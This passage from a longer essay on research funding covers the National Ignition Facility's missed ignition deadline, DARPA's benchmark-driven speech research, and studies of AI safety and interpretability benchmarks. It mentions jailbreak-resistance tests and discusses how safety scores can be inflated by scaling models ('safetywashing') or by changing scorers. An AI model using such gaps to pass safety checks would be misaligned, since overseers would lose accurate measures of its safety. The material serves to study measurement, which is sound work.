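The reviewers thought the codes were now of limited use for choosing the next experiment. Yet the campaign planned to continue its "semi-empirical" approach, in which scientists adjusted the capsule and the laser and tried again, without first working out why the codes were wrong. The reviewers supported this for the rest of 2012 because it would produce useful data, but considered ignition that year "highly unlikely". If the experiments did not progress substantially, they wanted the NNSA to switch to broader research into the physics.

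### From the missed deadline to ignition

The NNSA let the campaign end on 30 September 2012. Ignition experiments, which had taken about 80 percent of the laser's time for two years, then got less than half. The rest went to other weapons research and a small amount of basic science. Congress demanded a report on what had gone wrong and whether ignition was possible. The NNSA replied with a plan to study the physics before making any new promises.

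Researchers reached one of the two missed milestones fairly soon afterwards. Physics Today reported that an experiment in late 2013 with a different laser pulse released about 14 kilojoules, around half of it because fusion was heating the fuel. The laser had supplied well over a hundred times as much energy, so ignition was still far away.

In 2016 the NNSA was no longer sure that NIF would ever reach ignition. Its new goal was to find out by 2020 whether the facility could, and if not, why not. The American Institute of Physics's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016) quotes the NNSA's review, which blamed the earlier failure on codes that missed important physics and on "a failed approach to scientific program management". The physicist Stephen Bodner, who had predicted serious problems in 1995, said the review had vindicated him. He also said that solid-state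 lasers like NIF would not work.

Bodner was wrong about that. In August 2021 a capsule met the physical conditions for ignition, though it released less energy than the laser had delivered. On 5 December 2022, ten years and two months after the deadline, NIF passed the campaign's original test, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy.

The results have since improved a great deal. The table gives some of the successful experiments listed by IFPiLM, a Polish plasma physics institute. Gain is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy.

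| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.54 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.89 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.26 |
| 12 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.36 |
| 23 February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.44 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

The April 2025 experiment repeated an earlier design that had released about 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and more accurate laser delivery. The laboratory has lowered the laser's maximum energy while it repairs worn equipment, and is planning an upgrade that could raise the fusion energy above 30 megajoules.

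### Whether the deadline held back understanding

The timing of the work is the best evidence against the deadline. In its last months the campaign had little time for experiments that could explain the failure but would not themselves produce ignition. Outside reviewers warned that it was not closing the gap between simulations and experimental results, and the NNSA's own review later criticised how it had managed the science. *Optimism is not a strategy* (Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) points out that Livermore scientists eventually reached ignition conditions with a capsule design very different from the one in the campaign's plan. Faster work on the original design might therefore only have led to an earlier failure.

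Another review panel, led by the former laboratory director Alvin Trivelpiece, objected in principle to deadlines for discoveries. Edward Moses, who ran NIF, agreed that for science, "delivery on a schedule is not the normal way things are done", according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012). Both had reasons to say so at the time, because Trivelpiece's panel was urging the government not to cut the programme and Moses was about to miss the deadline.

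Defenders of the deadline can reply that it kept money and attention on a very hard problem. In *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, Koonin (2010) told the energy secretary that ignition was a goal of "overriding importance" for the whole department. Koonin, an under secretary, spent a day and a half on the campaign's technical details, which is attention few research teams receive. GAO found that a review panel then met seven times in just over two years. The campaign also produced excellent instruments and a large amount of data that exposed the errors in the codes. David Crandall, who had helped to oversee NIF, later said that discovering those errors was extremely important for the weapons programme.

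The deadline may even have helped end the failing approach. Without a date by which everyone expected an answer, the team could have kept adjusting capsules for longer. Kothe described this benefit of forcing a decision before it is too late, although here the decision came only after the campaign's money had run out.

But the budget suggests that the programme did not need a believable deadline to survive. In December 2012, after the miss, Quintenz put the 2013 budget for laser fusion and related research at about $448 million, only 6 percent less than the year before. NIF alone still received about $275 million in 2015, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Much of this money kept expensive facilities running that had other uses in weapons research. A programme without such a facility might have lost far more funding.

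It is hard to credit the change of management with ignition, because other things improved too. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) summarises a review by the NIF team, which lists a better understanding of what was going wrong, but also more detailed simulations, better instruments, much better capsules and a more energetic laser. Some of these improvements would have come anyway. Someone judging the slower programme after four years, in 2016, might have called it a failure too.

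The deadline most likely led the campaign's researchers to try repeatedly for ignition before they understood why the first attempts had failed. That probably wasted some of two years' laser time. It does not explain the other eight years of delay, which happened because the problem was much harder than almost anyone in the programme had thought.

Dropping the deadline also had a drawback, because managers who can replace a missed goal with a vaguer one may never have to admit failure. Stephen Dean, who led a non-profit that promotes fusion, complained in 2016 that the department no longer wanted "to be held to ignition" and had started to justify NIF by its weapons research instead. He compared this with the department's magnetic fusion programme, which officials promoted in 1980 by promising a working power plant by 2000 and later reclassified as science.

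### Milestones that managers can change

A funder can set milestones and still revise them later. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy technology, lets its programme directors change or drop milestones during a project, or end the project early. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney have studied this way of managing risk. The agency hires these directors for a few years at a time, largely for their technical knowledge, which lets them follow the research and discuss a new plan with the team.

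An example with invented numbers separates the two benefits. Suppose an agency funds ten projects for three years, at $1 million a year each. After one year, it turns out that four have a sound plan, three have a bad plan that the team could replace, and three have no prospect of success.

With fixed milestones, the agency spends $30 million and gets four successes. If its managers instead end the three hopeless projects after a year, they save $6 million. If they also set new milestones for the three projects with bad plans, and two of these succeed, the agency gets six successes for $24 million. The average cost per success falls from $7.5 million to $4 million.

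All this depends on whether managers can tell the projects apart. If they ended three at random, they would on average end 1.2 of the four sound ones. Teams must also be willing to report bad news. As in Manso's model, the threat of losing money after an early failure favours conventional methods, but the threat is weaker if managers usually respond to a failed plan by helping the team write a better one.

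Flexible milestones can also become meaningless if a manager deletes the ones a team has missed. An agency could guard against this by recording each change and the reason for it, and having outsiders read the record. The National Ignition Campaign revised its plans, and its list of milestones came from the fourth version. But its goal remained ignition by a fixed date, although by early 2012 a more useful milestone might have been a simulation that correctly predicted the next experiment.

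After the deadline had passed, the National Academies suggested planning for fusion power plants around a sequence of events without dates. *A Roadmap for Inertial Fusion Energy* rejects a timetable because nobody could predict the pace of scientific understanding. The first event is ignition, followed by enough gain for a power plant, and then the same gain many times a second with affordable targets. Each event would unlock the next stage of spending.

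This approach can still use numbers. The committee's rough test for a power plant was that the gain multiplied by the laser's efficiency should be at least 10. For a solid-state laser with an efficiency of 16 percent, the gain would have to be about 63, or 15 times NIF's record. That shows a legislator how much improvement is still needed without implying that anyone knows how long it will take. But a programme without dates can drift for years, so a funder would still need regular reviews.

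### Known and unknown routes

The cases suggest that milestones suit work that people understand how to do, and mislead when the model behind the schedule is wrong. Exascale teams knew roughly how fast the new computers would be and what their programs had to calculate. The ignition team knew its goal exactly, but its codes gave wrong predictions about how to reach it.

The rule applies to parts of a project as well as to the whole. At NIF, dates made sense for installing instruments, increasing the laser's energy and building concrete doors. They made less sense for the first ignition, which researchers did not yet know how to achieve. GAO has more recently asked the NNSA to use performance measures for the upkeep of its fusion facilities. This is sensible because engineers know how to replace worn parts.

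The rule is less useful if people can't tell in advance whether they have a known route. The NNSA thought it had one because its codes came from decades of weapons research. Fusion scientists had been too optimistic before. When the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls first proposed using lasers, he estimated that ignition would take about 1,000 joules, the laboratory's director recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), but it took two million.

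A funder can, however, check whether a schedule's predictions are coming true. Exascale teams measured their programs on smaller, earlier machines, compared the results with their targets and had several years to respond. At NIF, the gap between predicted and measured energy was known well before the deadline. A fivefold gap that remains after scientists have adjusted the model is a good reason to stop relying on dates based on it. Funders could also use the size of the gap as a performance metric, since narrowing it would mean that researchers understood more.

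Two projects are very little evidence for a general rule. They also differed in more than how well people understood how to reach the goal. The exascale project could succeed if only about half its applications did, while the ignition campaign had a single, all-or-nothing goal. Software is much easier to test repeatedly than a laser that needs a new, precisely made target for each experiment.

### A training run and an interpretability programme

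Neither project was about AI safety, so applying these few cases to AI is an inference. A large training run with established methods looks more like the exascale project. Engineers can set dates for installing the chips, preparing the data and starting the run. They can first train small models to predict how the larger model's errors should fall during training, then compare each saved version with the prediction. If the errors stop falling as expected, managers will know within days or weeks.

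Some results of a training run are harder to predict. A milestone for a particular new ability, or for safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations, would depend on a much less reliable theory of how training works. A run that used a fundamentally new method might also end like the ignition campaign, with every chip delivered on time but a disappointing model.

Researchers would also know how to do some of the work in an interpretability programme. A team could promise to build tools for recording a model's internal calculations, or to apply an established technique to a new model, by a certain date. But if a ministry asked the team to explain by September 2029 how a frontier model makes its decisions, the date would rest on guesses about what such an explanation looks like. The team would probably complete its milestones for equipment, staff and first experiments, and might state in its annual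 report that it had met five out of seven.

As the deadline approached, researchers would be tempted to keep producing explanations that looked good enough to pass instead of finding out why the earlier ones had failed. Managers could reduce that temptation by setting deadlines only for the tools and for regular outside reviews. They could ask the team to use its explanation to predict what the model will do, then report how often the predictions were right. Programme directors with technical knowledge could change the plan when the predictions failed, as they can at ARPA-E.

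Such a programme would still need a way to keep its funding and staff. The department funded ignition for ten years after the missed deadline, so states do sometimes continue to support research that fails to deliver on time. But ignition had an agreed definition that a legislator could understand, and a $3.5 billion laser that weapons scientists wanted to use anyway. Interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of success and no comparable machine, so a government might be much less patient with them after a missed deadline.

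## How benchmark scores came to steer AI research

US agencies lost patience with machine translation, a branch of AI research, in the 1960s. In about ten years, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work, mainly hoping to turn foreign technical papers into readable English. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee to advise the agencies, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. The committee, known as ALPAC, wrote in *Language and Machines* (1966) that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

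As evidence, the committee reported that people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editors could repair the output, but the edited translations cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while human translators on contract charged $33. The committee also reprinted sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration, such as "They prepare ammonite." These sentences were more readable than the output of four newer systems because the demonstration had used simple or selected text, while the newer systems had to translate an ordinary article on space biology.

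Pierce's committee recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science and have competent people judge proposals on their scientific worth. After others worried that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop funding the whole field, Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year. Thirty-three years after the report, the National Academies gave Congress advice about basic research that was much like the committee's.

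US agencies had been losing confidence in machine translation and cutting its funding for four or five years before the report appeared, according to Nelson (1967) in *Science*, though the report is usually remembered for ending most of that funding. In 1969 Pierce also attacked speech recognition, in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea. Pierce's criticism largely stopped funding for computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one programme in the early 1970s, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research by Koch and Peterson (2024).

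### Funding by reputation

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for long-term military research, funded other AI researchers generously. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programme, believed in funding people instead of projects, as HHMI does in biomedicine. Koch and Peterson describe grants of $2 million to $3 million a year to leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. These researchers also helped DARPA plan its next projects. When they struggled to explain the military value of their work, officials wrote that part of the proposal for them.

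HHMI has experts review its investigators closely, but DARPA's programme managers often lacked the knowledge to judge the work they were funding. DARPA-funded researchers kept to a "code of silence" and did not embarrass each other in front of officials, so managers watched for nervous speakers and bored audiences.

Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who trained in this period, recalls that researchers won their next grant by declaring every problem in the last proposal solved and promising something more ambitious. Church and Hestness (2019) call this a pyramid system in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. When Church wrote an early paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues said the field had already solved this problem and the rest of syntax. He presented his program anyway, and the audience was pleased to see one that worked.

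Reviewers in computational linguistics gave high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to the others, so expert review did not correct the problem. In the late 1980s, companies and funders lost faith in expert systems (programs that reasoned from rules written by hand), and much of the money for AI disappeared.

### The common task method

DARPA became interested in speech recognition again in the mid-1980s, but it still looked like a risky investment. Koch and Peterson trace the solution to Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, who proposed a contest in 1985. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Church and Hestness credit Wayne with restarting the funding, and believe that no American funder at the time would have paid for a programme without evaluation.

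The approach became known as the common task method. In speech recognition it worked roughly as follows:

1. The funder chooses a practical problem and reduces it to a task that researchers can attempt now, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud.
2. Organisers collect recordings and accurate transcripts. They share most of these with every team as training data and keep some back for the test.
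3. All the teams accept a single score.
4. Each team runs its program on the unseen recordings, and an outside body marks the results. DARPA used the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
5. The teams explain their methods to each other, including the winning one.
6. Once scores have improved enough, the funder sets a harder task.

The score was the word error rate. The marker compares the program's transcript with the correct one and counts the words that are wrong, missing or added:

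word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose the correct transcript is "send the ship to the northern port", which has seven words. A program that writes "send ship to northern port" leaves out two words, for an error rate of 29 percent. A program that writes "send the ship to the southern port" has an error rate of only 14 percent, even though its mistake changes the destination. Researchers knew the measure was crude but accepted it because everyone could calculate it in the same way.

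A programme manager could now compare teams without understanding how their programs worked. Teams could no longer choose flattering examples, as the translators had in 1954, because they did not know what would be in the test. The manager also had a number to show superiors when asking for next year's funding, and Sears had designed the contest partly to measure DARPA's return on its investment.

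*Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, NIST's account of the tests, reports that the lowest error rate for broadcast news fell from 27 percent in a 1995 pilot, which used a business programme on public radio, to 13.5 percent in 1998, on a wider selection of radio and television news. The recordings were different, so the software may not have become exactly twice as accurate. NIST also checked whether the gaps between teams could be due to chance. IBM came first in 1998, but its lead over a French laboratory and a Cambridge University group was not statistically significant. Church and Hestness point out that modern leaderboards, which rank AI systems by score, rarely include such a check.

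The tasks changed as the programs improved. The first set of shared recordings lasted about five years. Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* describes its replacement, which was meant to support research on unlimited vocabulary and spontaneous speech. This arrangement avoided the main weakness of the National Ignition Campaign's milestones, because DARPA could use each test's results to choose the next task and didn't have to predict when anyone would solve speech recognition.

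### Approaches that the scores rescued

The 1987 contest had two entrants, a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon and one from the company BBN that used a hidden Markov model. This statistical model estimates from recordings how likely each sequence of words is to have produced the sounds. BBN's program won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. A panel of theoretical linguists would probably not have funded a hidden Markov model. The models had existed since the 1960s, but theoretical linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", according to a BBN scientist whom Koch and Peterson interviewed.

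Neural networks, which are models made of many simple connected units, benefited in a similar way. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma attached to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, before it did strikingly well on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Wilson thinks that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might never have accepted it. In both cases, a checkable score protected an unfashionable idea from expert opinion, which is the opposite of the harm one would fear from legibility bias.

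Mark Liberman, a linguist who used to work at Bell Labs, has argued that DARPA started the tests partly to guard against fraud, but that their more valuable effect was to help researchers learn from each other. Because they shared data and a scoring method, they could quickly understand and reuse each other's methods, and newcomers could join in more easily. The statistician David Donoho has gone further and called the common task method part of machine learning's "secret sauce". Some researchers disliked the tests at first, and one of Liberman's colleagues said it was like being back in first grade, but money was scarce and researchers took part.

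### What the scores pushed aside

Church helped bring statistical methods back into the study of language, but later worried that these methods had succeeded too well. In 1993 he and others started a small workshop to make room for "a little work of a different kind". In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) complained that there was no longer much room for work of any other kind. Few papers in the field contained an evaluation at the start of the 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. Church wanted students to learn the neglected parts of linguistics as well, in case the field needed them again.

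Papers also started to explain less. Church and Hestness feared that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard", in which authors needed good numbers to publish but didn't have to say why a method worked. They also described "Godfrey's Gap", named after the researcher Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much better on standard tests than on the sponsors' real tasks. A funder could therefore receive reports of rapid progress and still be disappointed by the product.

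Koch and Peterson studied how far AI research as a whole had narrowed. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the tests, and read archives from the field's early decades. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords connected with five approaches to AI, and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each.

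Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while those on other approaches stayed roughly level and so made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field organised around one approach and one measure of success. They argue that when researchers need a record score to publish, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

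One example is the learning curve, a graph once common in machine-learning papers. It plotted a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from, so readers could see which methods needed the least data. Tables of final scores largely replaced it, and an efficient method with a slightly lower score then looked like a failure. Researchers also gave less priority to methods that people could understand. Decision trees, which were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, reach their answers by steps that a person can follow, unlike large neural networks. Interpretability researchers are now trying to recover some of that lost explainability.

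The study cannot show that benchmarks caused all of this. Researchers would have moved to deep learning in large numbers under any system that valued results, because it worked better on many problems. No comparable field of AI did without benchmarks, either. The timing suggests that scores alone were not enough to narrow the field, since several approaches flourished for 25 years after the first contest. Koch and Peterson explain that computers and datasets were still small in those years, so the approaches had similar accuracy, and that reviewers still cared about theory. The field narrowed only when one approach could use far more computing power than the others.

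This history is indirect evidence for the claim that state management favours capability research over safety research, because DARPA was choosing among ways to make computers more capable and hardly anyone was proposing safety research. It does show that a state funder can redirect a whole field by choosing what to measure, and that qualities left unmeasured, such as how understandable a system is, can suffer. But there was no healthy programme of exploratory research for DARPA's tests to take money from. Pierce's committee had asked for one, with expert review, and did not get it. Speech researchers in 1985 had to choose between a crude score and almost no funding, and interpretability researchers could face the same choice if a government lost patience with them.

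### Why scores and scale go together

The 1998 speech tests already suggested that more computing power could improve a score. IBM's winning program took about 2,000 hours to process an hour of speech and made errors on 13.5 percent of words. NIST held a second contest for programs that took less than ten hours, and the winner's error rate was 16.1 percent. IBM's program therefore ran for roughly 200 times as long and made about a sixth fewer errors, although different teams built the two programs.

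The decisive example was AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. LeNet had about 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), and AlexNet had 60 million. Its creators could train a network that large because they had GPUs and 1.3 million labelled photographs. Rival methods could not use GPUs or large datasets as well. Over the next decade, researchers found that larger networks trained on more data usually did better on benchmarks, and they called the strategy of increasing both "scaling".

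Larger networks are also harder to understand, so experts find it harder to judge a new model by anything except its results. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep learning as symbiotic, because benchmarks reward what deep learning does best and deep learning makes researchers rely more on benchmarks.

Scaling suits a manager because the gain is fairly predictable, even if each improvement costs more than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times as much computing removes a fifth of a model's errors. If a $1 million training run produces a model with an error rate of 20 percent, a $10 million run would reduce the rate to 16 percent and a $100 million run to 12.8 percent. The manager can put those figures in a budget request before spending anything. A scientist at Apple likewise told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing guarantees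 some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable".

A score target can favour a safe project over one with a higher average gain. If a manager has to raise a score by two points this year and can afford only one project, extra computing might offer a certain gain of three points. A new idea might have a one-in-five chance of adding 25 points and otherwise add nothing, for an average gain of five points. The idea is the better bet for the field, but it would miss the target four times out of five. An agency that could back ten such ideas, each with an independent chance, would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success, which is another reason to set targets for a portfolio rather than for each project.

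Exploratory safety work is in a weaker position than the new idea in this example, because it may add nothing to the score even if it succeeds. A manager could still have good reasons to buy chips. Scaling has produced systems with abilities that earlier methods never came close to, and safety researchers need powerful models to study. Companies have this incentive too. They paid for most of the growth after 2012, and by 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, while the US government was spending a little over $6 billion.

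The choice of benchmark has also become less independent. DARPA used to pick the task and NIST marked the answers, but *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that prominent AI benchmarks now serve market positioning more than scientific measurement. Many are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly contain science and mathematics questions. If a state programme adopted such scores as targets, it would be buying computing power to raise scores that companies had helped to make important.

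A funder can change the incentive by changing the rules. NIST's ten-hour limit in 1998 rewarded teams for using computing efficiently. An agency could also compare models trained on equal budgets, or bring back the learning curve. Safety scores would need the same care if they also rose with a model's general ability, because a manager could then meet a safety target by paying for a larger training run.

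## How much of AI safety research can be measured

Many safety scores rise with a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared a wide range of safety benchmarks with general ones and concluded that around half largely tracked general ability and the computing power used in training. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their main measure, the capabilities correlation, is how closely models' ranking on a safety benchmark follows their ranking on general ability.

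### How to test a safety benchmark

The method needs a single number for each model's general ability. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. A model's capability score is a weighted total of its row:

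capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ,₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ,₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ,₁₂

The weights come from the table's first principal component, the set of weights (with squares adding up to 1) that spreads the models' totals as widely as possible. Models that do well on one general benchmark usually do well on the others, so this total captured about 71 percent of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

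The next step is to rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and compare the two lists. If there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical lists give 100 percent, and exactly reversed lists give −100 percent. Suppose that five models come in the same order on both lists, except that the top two have changed places and so have the bottom two. Four models have moved by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent.

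Ren and colleagues also calculated the correlation between safety scores and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate. The table gives some of their results. In every row, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
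| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
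| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help to make weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations, and another language model marks the answers. General benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so MT-Bench followed general ability more closely than many tests of general ability did. This result is not very surprising, because people tend to prefer competent answers, but developers had been using such scores as evidence of alignment.

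Discrim-Eval's correlation with general ability is below the 40 percent threshold that Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation. Its scores must therefore depend mostly on something other than general ability, although that does not prove that it measures discrimination well. The figures come from models that were current in 2024, and the paper recommends recalculating them as training methods change.

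### Meeting a safety target with a larger model

Suppose a ministry pays a laboratory to raise a safety score from 60 to 70 within a year, and each extra point of general ability adds five points to the score. The laboratory could hire safety researchers and hope they find a better training method. It could also train a larger model with two more points of general ability and report a score of 70. The report would be accurate, but the ministry would have spent its safety budget on capability research.

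A high correlation does not guarantee that this would work, because ranks don't reflect the size of the differences. The score also has to rise steeply with ability, which Ren and colleagues checked separately. The larger model might even be safer in the way the benchmark tests. If so, they argue, safety researchers should leave that problem to scaling and work on problems that will remain in more capable models. But the same increase in ability would probably make the model more useful to someone building a weapon, as the WMDP result suggests.

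A larger model would not raise the score on every benchmark. In these results, more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well. A manager could do well on WMDP with a weak model, and get full marks on a refusal test with one that refused everything. The shortcut therefore depends on the benchmark, and where it is a larger model, a state that pays only for measurable safety work may end up favouring capability research as well.

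Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety research to appeal to funders. A programme manager could ask grant applicants for the capabilities correlation of any benchmark they propose to improve.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models in a similar order. Before the main analysis they dropped eight benchmarks that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems.

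Models' scores on different tests of general ability consistently agreed, but their scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model could score near the top of one refusal test and near the bottom of another. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in models released before and after October 2024.

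One example is BBQ, a popular test of bias. A model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

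"Bias" may cover several things, and each benchmark could measure one of them properly, so weak agreement between the benchmarks does not prove that they are badly made. But an official who reports that bias has fallen by a tenth would have to explain which kind.

Some of the disagreement between safety benchmarks comes from how they score responses. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five benchmarks that test how models respond to harmful requests. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is another language model instructed to judge the responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models with all 25 combinations of prompts and scorers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97 percent of the responses to its own prompts unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, rated about 12 percent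 of the same responses unsafe. A ministry could therefore report a large improvement in safety by changing only the scorer.

Changing the scorer generally moved the results more than changing the prompts, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because they had so few models. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under most combinations. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance spanned nine positions. The benchmarks also agreed much more about fraud (average correlation 0.84) than about privacy (0.29). A funder could reasonably use such tests to identify very unsafe models, but should not use them to reward small moves in the middle of the ranking.

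Even perfect agreement would leave large gaps in coverage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only risks their designers had already identified. Just two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most reduced safety to a pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

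A pass rate also omits how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues account for this by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful ones. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common, so in every million queries the model would fail to refuse about 69 hateful requests, roughly six times the 11 for self-harm.

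### What interpretability benchmarks score

Ren and colleagues excluded transparency, the area closest to interpretability, from their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. Researchers have since built several, many of which test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature will represent one concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form:

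*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*h* + *b*ₔ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *h* is the list of features and *x̂* is the autoencoder's attempt to reconstruct *x*. The *W*s and *b*s are numbers that the autoencoder learns. ReLU turns negative values into zeros, which switches the corresponding features off. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature values, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the passages that switch on a feature and work out what they have in common.

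Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of features. Karvonen and colleagues explain how this can mislead. An autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory give each list of activations its own feature. It would then reconstruct every list perfectly, using one feature at a time, without explaining anything. Real autoencoders have subtler faults. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95 percent of them and miss a seemingly arbitrary 5 percent because other features have absorbed those cases.

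SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders with eight metrics. For one, a language model describes a feature and then predicts which passages will activate it. Another measures whether researchers can change one fact without disturbing others, for example by making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, was much better at separating concepts but did slightly worse on the traditional measures, so a funder paying for reconstruction accuracy would have rejected it.

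The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, compares a wider range of methods. One part concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task. For example, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it with those from an altered sentence, then see how much of the model's preference for "Mary" survives:

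faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(empty))

*m* is the strength of the preference, and "empty" means that researchers have replaced everything. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and 0 when empty, faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for circuits containing between 0.1 percent and 100 percent of the model's connections, so a method does best if it finds small circuits with high faithfulness.

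A second part tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular concept. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons, and a method that learned from labelled examples did best. Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. In a contest later that year, entrants improved on earlier methods in both parts, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). The common task method that revived speech recognition can therefore work for some interpretability research too.

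The tasks, which include two-digit sums and school science questions, are still far from the problems that worry safety researchers. The largest model in the original study had 8 billion parameters. A method that finds every circuit for addition could still miss a hidden goal in a frontier model.

### Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders

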